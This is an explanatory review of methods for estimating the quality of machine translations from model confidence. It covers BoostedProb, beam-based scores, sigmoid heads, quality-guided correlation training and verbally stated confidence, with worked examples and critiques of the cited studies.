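To show that ambiguity is the cause, Dinh and Niehues compared two tasks performed by Whisper Large V3, an OpenAI model that can transcribe speech or translate it into English. A recording has essentially one correct transcript but many correct translations. When Whisper transcribed, most of the tokens it chose had probabilities close to 1. When it translated recordings from the same collection, the probabilities were spread much more widely.

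In one Vietnamese recording, a speaker says that animals such as elephants and giraffes often come close to cars. After "Some animals", Whisper divided most of the probability between a comma, "like" and "such as", any of which would have been fine. It then gave "elephants" a high probability, but no token was probable for the giraffes, and Whisper wrote "raccoons". Both "such as" and "raccoons" had a reduced probability, though only "raccoons" was a mistake. The probabilities of the other tokens distinguish the two cases, because "such as" had probable alternatives and "raccoons" did not.

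### Adding up the probable tokens

Dinh and Niehues use this difference in a method called BoostedProb. It needs no training and no extra translations, only the probabilities the model has already computed. At each position, the method sorts the tokens from most to least probable, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and looks for significant drops, where

$$p_{(i)} - p_{(i+1)} > \max\bigl(0.3\,p_{(i)},\; 0.005\bigr)$$

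The method then cuts the ranked list of token probabilities after the last significant drop. If the model's chosen token is above the cut, its score is the sum of all the probabilities above the cut. Otherwise, its score is its own probability. The score of a translation is the average of its token scores.

Suppose the four most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.08, with probabilities that fall in small steps from 0.016.

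| Step | Drop | Drop needed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.105 | no |
| 0.30 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 | no |
| 0.25 to 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.075 | yes |
| 0.02 to 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.006 | no |

The cut comes after the third token, so each of the first three gets a score of 0.90, while the fourth keeps 0.02. Entropy can't distinguish the first three tokens from the fourth, because it is the same whichever token the model chooses.

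The rule is sensitive to small changes in low probabilities because it looks for the last significant drop, not the largest. If the fifth token had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.016, the drop from 0.02 would be 0.01, more than the 0.006 needed. The cut would then come after the fourth token, and that token's score would rise from 0.02 to 0.92. Dinh and Niehues chose the values of 30% and 0.005 on held-out data for three models, and these values were at or near the best setting for all three.

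### Correlations on translation, summaries and answers

The February 2025 preprint called the method Dominant Mass Probability. The figures below come from the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 and are Pearson correlations with automatic quality scores. DeltaLM is a pre-trained Transformer that the researchers trained further for translation, Tower is a language model adapted to translation, and Bloomz and Llama are general language models.

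| Task | Model | Raw probability | Entropy | BoostedProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech translation, Vietnamese–English | Whisper | 0.112 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Speech translation, German–English | Whisper | 0.213 | 0.402 | 0.385 |
| Speech translation, Chinese–English | Whisper | 0.053 | 0.387 | 0.424 |
| Translation, English–German | NLLB | 0.141 | 0.480 | 0.525 |
| Translation, Chinese–English | DeltaLM | 0.253 | 0.082 | 0.688 |
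| Translation, Chinese–English | Tower | 0.005 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| Summarising news | Bloomz 560M | −0.003 | 0.176 | 0.210 |
| Summarising news | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Maths problems | Bloomz 560M | −0.002 | 0.111 | 0.009 |
| Maths problems | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.007 | 0.006 | 0.111 |
| University exams | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.228 | 0.310 |

The average correlation over the ten translation tests was 0.15 for raw probability, 0.30 for entropy and 0.40 for BoostedProb. Over the nine tests on summaries and answers, it was 0.01, 0.10 and 0.12 respectively. The abstract reports that BoostedProb's average gain over raw probability is 0.194, which matches an earlier table with 16 tests. The published averages for all 19 tests give a gain of 0.185.

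The results on summaries and answers are weak evidence either way, because they depend heavily on how quality is measured. The table measures quality with BARTScore, the probability that another model, BART, assigns to the output given the input. This is a poor measure of whether the answer to a maths problem is right. For the Llama 3.2 summaries, BoostedProb's correlation with quality ranged from 0.099 to 0.619 across four quality measures. Raw probability had a correlation of −0.207 with ROUGE-L, which counts words that the summary shares with a reference in the same order. When a large language model judged the maths answers instead, raw probability's correlation with quality was still below 0.03 for all three Llama and Bloomz models.

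For translation, Dinh and Niehues measured quality with XCOMET, a learned metric. They also used human ratings, but for these they had NLLB and an older translation model, Prism, score the output of other systems. For English–German, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.070 for raw probability, 0.161 for entropy and 0.173 for BoostedProb. For Chinese–English, it was 0.182, 0.209 and 0.238. CometKiwi, which was trained on human ratings, reached 0.328 and 0.385. BoostedProb was therefore better than raw probability, but it beat entropy by only 0.01 to 0.03. When NLLB translated by sampling with five random seeds, BoostedProb's lead over entropy was within the variation between runs for English–German (0.481 ± 0.039 against 0.449 ± 0.030), but clearly larger than that variation for Chinese–English.

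### How much of the gain comes from length?

Some of raw probability's weakness may be unrelated to ambiguity. In the preprint, Dinh and Niehues specify that their baseline is the product of the token probabilities, with no correction for length. The published version is less explicit, but Whisper's baseline correlations are identical in both versions, so it probably used the product as well. BoostedProb takes an average, so the main comparison changes the treatment of length as well as the treatment of ambiguity.

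The product of token probabilities puts long outputs at a disadvantage, as *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) confirms for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. On German–English translation, the model's sequence probability fell as outputs became longer, while three learned metrics rated long and short translations about equally. Ranking translations by the product therefore partly ranks them by length, which is almost unrelated to their quality.

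Whisper's transcripts suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. For German, Spanish and Chinese recordings, raw probability had correlations of 0.346 to 0.375 with transcript accuracy, compared with 0.053 to 0.213 with translation quality. Multiplying token probabilities penalises long transcripts too, so something else must make raw probability less informative for translation. Ambiguity is the obvious candidate, although the two tasks use different quality measures. BoostedProb hardly changed the results for transcripts, as expected when only one token is right.

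Testing single words removes the effect of length. Dinh and Niehues did this with translations from other Transformers, in which professional translators had marked the wrong words for Yang and colleagues. They measured agreement with these marks using the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. BoostedProb, applied to the probabilities of the models that produced the translations, raised the correlation from 0.143 to 0.146 for English–German and from 0.176 to 0.232 for English–Chinese.

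These gains are much smaller than those for whole sentences. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the sentence-level improvement comes from averaging. The main results don't include a comparison with the plain average of the token probabilities, which would have settled this.

Taking the lowest token score in the sentence worked better than averaging the scores. On held-out translations, its average correlation was 0.370, against 0.314 for the mean, which dilutes the effect of a single bad word. Dinh and Niehues kept the mean because they wanted a score that reflects the whole sentence.

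### Confidence from the shape of the beam outputs

A model also divides probability between whole translations when several are correct. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, therefore run a beam search with 100 outputs and examine how the sequence probabilities fall from the most probable output to the least. They assume that a confident model gives a few outputs, whether one or ten, much higher probabilities than the rest.

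Their simpler score is the probability of the best output divided by that of the $k$th best, with $k$ chosen on held-out data. If the best output has a probability of 0.02 and the 100th has 0.00002, the ratio is 1,000. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0002 give the same ratio, so a good translation isn't penalised merely because all the probabilities are low. If the best output has 0.0004 and the 100th has 0.0002, the ratio is only 2.

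The other score, tail thinness, rescales the 100 probabilities so that they add up to 1 and sums their squares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} q_i^2$$

The result is 1 if one output has all the rescaled probability, 0.33 if three outputs share it equally, and 0.01 if 100 do.

Flores and colleagues trained two small models, BART and Flan-T5, on each task. The figures are Spearman correlations with a quality score, which is BLEU for translation, word overlap with the correct answer for questions, and ROUGE-L for summaries. "Dropout agreement" is the measure from Fomicheva and colleagues' tests, here computed with ten outputs.

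| Data | Model | Average token probability | Dropout agreement | Ratio | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Filipino | BART | 0.473 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.649 |
| Translation, Filipino | Flan-T5 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| Translation, German | BART | 0.028 | 0.424 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| Translation, German | Flan-T5 | 0.370 | 0.462 | 0.209 | 0.190 |
| Translation, Russian | BART | 0.530 | 0.374 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
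| Translation, Russian | Flan-T5 | 0.023 | 0.486 | 0.491 | 0.506 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | BART | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.505 | 0.493 |
| News summaries (CNN) | BART | 0.109 | 0.255 | 0.103 | 0.100 |

The new scores were clearly better for BART's translations but didn't help BART on the news summaries. With Flan-T5, they were worse than the ordinary average on two of the three translation sets. Summing the probabilities of the top outputs, the whole-sentence equivalent of BoostedProb, gave BART a correlation of only 0.165 for German, so the shape of the distribution was more informative than the total in that case.

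All of these correlations are absolute values, so a score that gave bad translations higher confidence than good ones would look just as good in the table as one that did the reverse. The models were also barely trained for some of the tasks. The German ones saw 200 batches of ten sentence pairs, so many of their translations were probably poor.

Tail thinness has a further problem if the rescaling applies a softmax to the probabilities, as the paper describes. At the temperature of 1 used for translation, an output with a probability of 0.3 and 99 outputs with 0.001 each would become 0.013 and 0.010 each. If all 100 outputs for a long sentence have tiny probabilities, they come out almost equal whatever their real proportions. The score would then depend heavily on the size of the raw probabilities, and so on sentence length. The ratio avoids this problem and did about as well on BART's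 German and Russian translations. Both scores require 100 beam-search outputs for each sentence, so they take far more computation than BoostedProb.

### A second output layer in which tokens don't compete

The methods above work around the softmax. The sigmoid head, an extra output layer that Dinh and Niehues proposed in January 2026, scores tokens independently, as SCONES does. This removes the competition between tokens, but the training data can reintroduce it.

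Suppose the German "Ich werde anfangen" appears twice in the training data, once as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". If training treats every token other than the reference as wrong, then "begin" is right in one example and wrong in the other. With a score of $s$ for "begin", the loss over the two examples is

$$-\log s - \log(1 - s)$$

which is lowest at $s = 0.5$. The tokens no longer compete within the softmax, but each still ends up with half.

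The sigmoid head avoids this by treating only ten sampled tokens as wrong at each position, and by never sampling from the group that BoostedProb's rule identifies as probable. When the reference uses "start", "begin" is in that group and is not penalised. Its score can then rise towards 1, because only examples in which "begin" is correct affect it.

The effect of this exclusion depends on the model. For the base-size English–German Transformer, training a sigmoid head on wrong tokens sampled by frequency raised the correlation with XCOMET from 0.199 to 0.521, and leaving out the probable tokens raised it to 0.588. For DeltaLM, the same steps raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.209 and then to 0.508, so most of the improvement came from the exclusion. When the wrong tokens were sampled uniformly, translations of every quality got scores close to 1. Most tokens in a vocabulary are so obviously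 wrong that the model learns little from rejecting them.

The sigmoid head's sentence score is again a product of token scores, so it doesn't benefit from averaging the way BoostedProb does. But a product of scores near 1 shrinks slowly as sentences get longer, so some of the sigmoid head's advantage may still come from being less sensitive to length.

For Tower's translations from English into nine languages, the correlations were 0.145 to 0.183 for ordinary probability, 0.370 to 0.595 for BoostedProb and 0.391 to 0.566 for the sigmoid head. The sigmoid head beat BoostedProb for seven of the nine languages. On biomedical translations by other systems, Tower's sigmoid head had an average correlation of 0.325 with human ratings, compared with 0.314 for BoostedProb and 0.197 for CometKiwi. CometKiwi did better than the sigmoid head (0.377 against 0.217) on texts from the WMT competition, which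 supplied its training data. On the biomedical texts, the sigmoid head's additional layer improved little on BoostedProb, which needs no training.

Tests on paraphrases and questions come closer to measuring whether the score works as a literal probability. Dinh and Niehues used another language model to label each output right or wrong, then calculated the binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes and is lower for better probabilities.

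| Outputs | Ordinary probability | BoostedProb | Sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, French paraphrases | 8.85 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| Tower, English paraphrases | 11.67 | 1.93 | 1.06 |
| OLMo 1B, maths problems | 12.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, general questions | 9.42 | 6.22 | 1.70 |

Giving every output a score of 0.5 would give a cross-entropy of 0.69. The sigmoid head is much better than the raw product, but it was worse than this constant on English paraphrases and general questions, and barely better on maths problems. Without further calibration, none of these scores can be read as the probability that an output is correct.

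### When one of the probable words is wrong

BoostedProb and the sigmoid head assume that when several tokens are probable, they are all correct. To check this, Dinh and Niehues showed two Vietnamese-speaking students the probable tokens in 50 samples for each task. The students accepted 89.0% of the tokens for translation and 66.9% for transcription.

The 89% may overstate how well the method works, because many groups contain only one token and so have no probability to share. Suppose that out of 100 positions, 70 have one probable token and 30 have two, and that the most probable token is always valid. If 89% of these 130 tokens are valid, then only about half of the 30 second tokens are valid.

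The result for transcription is more worrying. If each group contained the one right token, a share of 66.9% would mean that the groups averaged 1.5 tokens and that every extra token was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that groups of more than one token occurred only in translation. The alternative is that a third of the single tokens were wrong, which is implausible for a strong model transcribing English. Either way, the rule classed wrong tokens as probable.

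The sigmoid-head paper gives the example of the German sentence "Schnelle Lieferung und gute Verarbeitung", which reads like a customer review praising fast delivery and a well-made product. After "Fast delivery and good", Tower gave "processing" a probability of 0.57 and "workmanship" 0.30. Dinh and Niehues list both as valid, but "processing" would make most readers think of how the shop handled the order. If each word is a single token, BoostedProb gives both a score of about 0.9. If the model chose "processing", this score would not warn the user, whereas the raw probability of 0.57 would have indicated some uncertainty.

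The probabilities 0.57 and 0.30 do not show whether the two words are synonyms or one of them is a mistake. The same distribution could come from a choice between "begin" and "start" or from uncertainty over whether a pronoun refers to a man or a woman. A method that uses only the sizes of the probabilities cannot distinguish these cases. BoostedProb assumes that the model's choice is correct in both, so it hides the errors where the model also gave the right word a substantial probability.

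BoostedProb's gains may not depend on finding the correct alternatives. In a test on words marked by human translators, Dinh and Niehues replaced their rule with a fixed group of the five or seven most probable tokens, depending on the model. For English–German, this gave Matthews correlations of 0.203 with NLLB and 0.190 with Prism, almost the same as the original rule's 0.204 and 0.193. A fixed group size doesn't adjust to the number of good wordings at each position, so the score may work mainly because a token outside the most probable group is more likely to be an error.

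The assumption is least reliable for weak models. The smallest Whisper model translated a Chinese sentence about trains, cars and other vehicles as "There we have it." After "There we", it divided most of the probability among "are", "have" and "go", all common English continuations unrelated to the recording. BoostedProb gave this a higher score, as if the model had several good translations to choose from. For very weak Whisper models, it was a worse guide to quality than raw probability, so using it to detect severe failures is risky. Dinh and Niehues recommend scoring a weak model's translations with a stronger one.

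Beam-based scores have the same weakness. Flores and colleagues describe a confident Flan-T5 translation into Filipino that changed "archipelagos and lakes" to "archipelagos and land." The sigmoid head is less directly affected because it uses the group of probable tokens only to decide which tokens not to penalize during training. But if a wrong word regularly appears in that group alongside the reference word, the head never learns from those examples that the word is wrong.

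Telling synonyms from mistakes requires information about meaning. Dinh and Niehues describe a method by Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) that identifies which alternatives mean the same as the chosen token and which contradict it, then calculates the score from these alone. If the method compares meanings correctly, "start" would support "begin", while "processing" would count against "workmanship".

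## Language models trained to make probability follow quality, or asked for their confidence

Training can also make a translation model's probabilities reflect meaning, if a network that judges translations guides the training. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, tried this on language models that already translated well. They wanted better translations to have higher probabilities, so that beam search would find them and the probabilities would better indicate quality.

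Most earlier methods do not change the model's probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, the system produces many translations and a quality-estimation network picks the one it rates highest. MBR decoding instead picks the translation that agrees most with the others. Both methods are slow; the strongest system in the 2024 WMT competition, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tower, sampled 100 translations for every prompt. Wu and colleagues do the sampling and rating once, during training.

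### Training on a correlation

For each source sentence, the method takes $k$ sampled translations and gives each one two numbers. One is $z_i$, the log-probability under the model in training. The other is $q_i$, a quality score from CometKiwi-XXL, a large quality-estimation network. The method then standardises both sets of numbers, subtracting the average $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss is

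$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pearson}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

Without the minus sign, this is the Pearson correlation between log-probability and quality, so reducing the loss raises the correlation. Here are four invented candidates for one sentence:

| Candidate | Log-probability | Standardised | Quality | Standardised | Product | Log-probability in a perfect ranking |
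|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1.34 | 0.70 | −0.45 | −0.6 | −8 |
| B | −6 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 0.6 | −4 |
| C | −8 | −0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.2 | −6 |
| D | −10 | −1.34 | 0.60 | −1.34 | 1.8 | −10 |

The correlation is the average of the products, 0.4. The model gives A the highest probability, although B and C are better. With the log-probabilities in the last column, the correlation would be 1 and B would rank first.

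The sign of the correlation's derivative with respect to $z_i$ gives the direction of each change. The derivative is proportional to $\tilde q_i - \rho\,\tilde z_i$, where $\tilde z_i$ and $\tilde q_i$ are the standardised values of $z_i$ and $q_i$, and $\rho$ is the correlation. This expression is −0.98 for A, 1.16 for B, 0.63 for C and −0.81 for D, so training lowers A and D and raises B and C. The four values add up to zero, so the loss moves candidates relative to one another without pushing the whole group up or down.

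Wu and colleagues therefore add a second term, ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-rated candidate (B in the example), to keep good translations probable in absolute terms.

A common alternative, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), uses only the best and worst candidates. Here it would compare B with D, a pair the model already ranks correctly, and would not directly lower the probability of A, the candidate that causes the problem.

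### Better translations from a small beam

The training set had only 2,009 English sentences, with 16 translations of each into every target language. GPT-4o-mini produced the translations in the main experiments, but the models also improved when they trained on their own samples instead.

Wu and colleagues tested the models on the 2024 WMT texts, translating from English into nine languages with a beam size of 5. These are average XCOMET scores:

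| Tower model | Official instruction-tuned version | Fine-tuned on best samples | CPO | Correlation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 85.5 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 86.7 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

Fine-tuning on the best samples alone did no better than the official version, so imitating GPT-4o-mini's best translations can't explain the gain, and the worse candidates evidently helped too.

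A third model, TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B, gained 2.7 XCOMET points. In the four languages that allow a comparison, its CometKiwi-XL scores were within 0.6 points of the 70-billion-parameter system's scores with 100 samples. Wu and colleagues estimate that their model is about 200 times faster.

They also compared beam search with best-of-N sampling, using CometKiwi-XXL to pick the best sample and COMET to measure the result. Beam search with a beam size of 5 did worse than the best of 10 samples before training, but about as well as the best of 100 afterward. Training had made probability a much better guide for choosing between candidate translations of the same sentence.

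This doesn't settle whether very wide beams are now safe, because Wu and colleagues did not try a beam size of 200 or exact search. Their sampling also leaves out the least probable tokens, so empty translations were probably rare among the candidates. The correlation term can't directly lower the probability of an output that isn't a candidate.

### The trained score against expert ratings

The researchers tested average log-probability as an estimate of translation quality. They correlated each translation's value with expert MQM ratings, using about 1,000 translations for each language pair, English–German and English–Russian.

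Enlarging the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved its translations but barely changed the correlation between probability and quality. Fine-tuning on more of the best samples raised the Spearman correlation for English–German from about 0.515 to 0.54, but the improvement did not hold across languages. Correlation training helped much more, and the 13-billion-parameter model's probability ended up correlating with quality better than the scores from CometKiwi, which was trained on human ratings.

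That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the CometKiwi it beat dates from 2022, while the teacher was a much larger version from 2023. The teacher was also trained on human ratings, so human judgements reached the model indirectly, although Wu and colleagues stress that they used none themselves. The rated translations are older than the Tower models, so the models were scoring other systems' work. The test doesn't show how well the score predicts the quality of a model's own beam-search output.

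The advantage over CometKiwi also did not appear in a harder test, WMT25. The same Amsterdam group's entry, UvA-MT, scored translations by likelihood and finished behind the 2022 CometKiwi.

### A ranking without a scale

Subtracting 20 from every log-probability doesn't change the Pearson correlation. In the example, it would lower B's log-probability from −4 to −24, and its probability from about 0.018 to about 0.00000000004, but the correlation would still be 1. The fine-tuning term favours the higher probability, but it rewards the probability of one exact wording, which isn't the chance that the translation is right. Wu and colleagues call their method calibration, but by Guo and colleagues' definition it trains ranking ability.

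*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to convert a raw score, such as a log-probability, into an expected quality between 0 and 1. Both use a held-out set of outputs whose quality is known. One sorts these outputs into bins by raw score and reports each bin's average quality, which can change how two outputs rank. The other fits a curve that never reverses direction, so the ranking stays the same. The resulting number is the probability that a translation is right only if the held-out labels record whether each translation is right.

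Such a curve needs scores that mean the same thing for every sentence, and the correlation loss doesn't require this because it standardises each sentence's candidates separately. Consider two sentences with three candidates each:

| Sentence | Quality of candidates | Log-probabilities | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | −30, −32, −34 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | −5, −7, −9 | 1 |

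The correlation term is as low as it can be, but every translation of the hard sentence outscores every translation of the easy one. The trained Tower models evidently don't behave like this, since the expert ratings covered many different sentences and the correlation rose. What the models learned about candidates for one sentence must partly carry over to others, perhaps because they use the same parameters for every sentence. The loss doesn't guarantee that what they learned will carry over to new kinds of text.

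Standardising can also make the model train partly on noise in the teacher's quality scores. If all 16 candidates are good and their scores differ by only a hundredth of a point, the method stretches those differences until they count as much as the difference between a good translation and a bad one.

### Errors learned from the teacher

This noise matters because quality-estimation networks are weakest where translations are good. *In the Blind* (2026) compared three networks, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, with human ratings of WMT25 translations. When two translations differed in quality, each network's scores matched the human preference only 56% to 58% of the time. Among the translations that people rated best for each paragraph, CometKiwi's scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.071, compared with 0.495 for MetricX.

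A teacher's scores can also be consistently biased. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that a large CometKiwi model strongly favours adequacy (how fully a translation conveys the source's meaning) over fluency (how naturally it reads). A model trained on such scores might assign high probability to accurate but stiff sentences, and the teacher would then rate its translations highly despite their stiffness. Kocmi and colleagues' warning about using metrics to rank systems that choose their outputs with quality estimation applies equally to systems trained on it.

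Wu and colleagues answer this concern in two ways. They first trained TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B with three different teachers and measured each result with all three metrics:

| Gain measured in | Taught by CometKiwi-XXL | Taught by XCOMET | Taught by COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| XCOMET | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| COMET | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Training with any of the three metrics improved scores on every metric, so the model can't have learned only the quirks of one. But the first two metrics each improved most when the model was trained with them, which suggests that it partly adapted to the metric used in training. The three metrics are also related and come from the same company, and the researchers used XCOMET to choose which version of each model to keep. Training with COMET produced the smallest gains, even on COMET scores. Wu and colleagues think this is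 because COMET compares each candidate with a reference translation and so gives good translations that are worded differently too low a score.

The human comparison is stronger evidence. Native speakers of the target language rated 200 English–Chinese translations from the original model and 200 from the trained one on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model produced them. The trained model won 106 comparisons, lost 32 and tied 62. Its translations averaged 5.49, against 4.77 for the original's, and 137 of them received the top rating, against 67. Six of the original model's translations scored below 3, and none of the trained model's did. For English–Russian, the trained model won 93 comparisons, lost 44 and tied 63.

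Many of the Chinese improvements were in grammar, wording or tone, which counts against the worry about stiff translations. However, 23 of the 67 translations that had been perfect got worse after training. The ratings show that the trained model translates better, but nobody compared them with the model's probability scores, so they don't show whether users could spot the remaining bad translations from those scores.

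Members of the group have since used a slower method for competition. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generated candidates one after another, prompting for refinements. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes was chosen. On the WMT25 data, pairwise voting clearly beat scoring each candidate separately and picking the highest. Quality matters more than speed in a competition, so the change is little evidence of whether correlation training is worthwhile for everyday use.

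### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can also output a confidence rating, as words or a number. In principle, this avoids the problem of several correct wordings, because the model can give both "begin" and "start" a high rating. Marashian and colleagues tested such ratings on the same Aya23 and Llama3-70B translations they used to measure the calibration of token probabilities.

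The researchers asked the model for its confidence in five ways. In one, the model listed every passage it was unsure about. In the other four, it rated each word or each token in a separate prompt, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The researchers converted the labels to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. The prompts described the translation as the work of "an LLM", without telling the model that the translation was its own.

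The table gives averages over five target languages. F1 combines the share of wrong tokens that a method flags with the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and a perfect score is 1. AUROC is the chance that a random correct token gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3 | AUROC, Aya23 | AUROC, Llama3 | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3 |
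|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | – | – | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
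| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Stated confidence found errors about as well as token probability did, but neither did it well. The best way of asking depended on the model. Asking for word labels gave the highest F1 with Llama3-70B, but with Aya23 only random guessing scored lower. XCOMET, a trained network, did better. Sarti and colleagues reported an average precision of 0.16 for its best version on Aya23's translations, against 0.10 for entropy.

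The numbers were badly calibrated because they were too low. The prompt's instruction to look for "any deviation", including subtle shifts of tone and style, may have contributed. The prompt also gave 0.2 as an example of a low score and 0.8 as a high one, and 97% of Aya23's numbers for words were multiples of 0.2. Both models gave only multiples of 0.1, so if a user asks for a percentage, the difference between 83% and 87% probably means little. The labels were better calibrated, but their ECE depends on which number the researchers assigned to each label.

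The models' stated confidence was only weakly correlated with their probabilities, with a highest average Spearman correlation of 0.17. In one test, a model translated the mock-archaic "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian with a verb for irrigating instead of ploughing. The wrong verb's four tokens had probabilities of 0.17, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. The first token of the sentence was correct but had the lowest probability, 0.09. When asked for its confidence, the model gave the whole verb the lowest rating and everything else the highest.

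Two equally informative but unrelated signals could be more useful together, though Marashian and colleagues did not test combining them. Both are only slightly better than guessing, so the low correlation may also mean that both are mostly noise.

Asking a model for its confidence also uses more tokens than reading its token probabilities, which come with the translation. Prompts that asked about every word used an average of 6,000 to 12,600 tokens per translation, depending on the model and language, while prompts that asked for a list used about 120 to 210.

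A model's stated confidence also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six language models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. When the answer appeared as the model's own reply, its stated percentage was on average 18 points higher than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. With verbal labels, the difference was 27 points. Someone who asks a chatbot "How sure are you?" right after a translation may therefore get an inflated figure. Pasting the translation into a new message as the user's text would be closer to the setting that Marashian and colleagues tested, although neither study compared the two approaches for translation.

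### When users can't see the probabilities

Stated confidence is attractive partly because it needs only text. Vashurin and colleagues note that companies often give users only the generated text. This is normal in a chat window or on a translation website. Programmers may get more. Marashian and colleagues point out that closed models frequently return the probabilities of each output token and its most probable alternatives.

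| Score | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, agreement between samples | Text only |
| Sequence probability, average log-probability | Probability of each output token |
| Entropy, BoostedProb | Probabilities of the alternatives too |
| Monte Carlo dropout, correlation training | The model itself |

If a service returns only the top few alternatives, a programmer can estimate entropy but not calculate it exactly.

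Users who can see a model's text but not its probabilities can still estimate confidence by comparing several translations of the same sentence. Vashurin and colleagues tested this with two language models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on French–English and German–English news. One method uses a classifier to judge whether each translation follows from the others, and treats wide agreement as confidence. When the researchers measured quality with AlignScore, a learned comparison with the reference, methods of this kind beat those that used probabilities. With COMET there was no clear winner, and simple probability-based scores did best for Mistral. Users without access to probabilities therefore don't necessarily get worse confidence scores, but they have to generate several translations instead of one.

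### Instruction tuning and translation probabilities

Most language models in use have undergone instruction tuning, which trains them to carry out requests. This tuning makes their probabilities less reliable on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points across six models, but also raised the ECE by 13.1 points. Huang and colleagues saw overconfidence regardless of the tuning data.

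Instruction tuning may harm calibration most in less common languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuning on widely used languages made models more confident but hardly more accurate in languages with little data.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that, for general text, instruction tuning lowers the entropy of a model's output but makes the model worse at predicting real text. If the same happens in translation, the model would concentrate its probability on fewer wordings, and the probabilities it assigns to its translations would rise without the translations getting better.

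There is little direct evidence on translation. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on English–Afrikaans translation, question answering and maths problems. This was training for single tasks, not general instruction tuning. The study tested 12 confidence scores by discarding the least confident outputs first and tracking the quality of the rest. Across 216 combinations of score, model and task, fine-tuning made the scores rank outputs worse in 112 and better in 104. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict whether it will help or hurt.

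The even split between improvements and declines may be an artefact. For BART's Afrikaans translations, the result for average token probability improved by 0.209 and the result for average entropy fell by 0.208. The two changes are also nearly equal and opposite in most of the other tests. Entropy is high when confidence is low, so this pattern suggests that the researchers did not reverse the sign of entropy before counting improvements. If so, they counted many improvements among the 112 declines and also counted some declines as improvements.

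Average token probability doesn't have this problem, and fine-tuning made it better at ranking Afrikaans translations for five of the six models, all but Gemma 2 9B. This gain is hard to interpret because some models weren't producing proper translations before fine-tuning. Between the first and last rounds of training, only two of the 110 declines were statistically significant.

Marashian and colleagues' measurements suggest that the overconfidence seen on multiple-choice questions doesn't carry over directly to translation. Their two instruction-tuned models gave the tokens of their translations too little probability, possibly because a sentence usually has several good translations, while a multiple-choice question has one right answer. Without the same measurements from before instruction tuning, it is unclear whether tuning made the models' translation probabilities better or worse.
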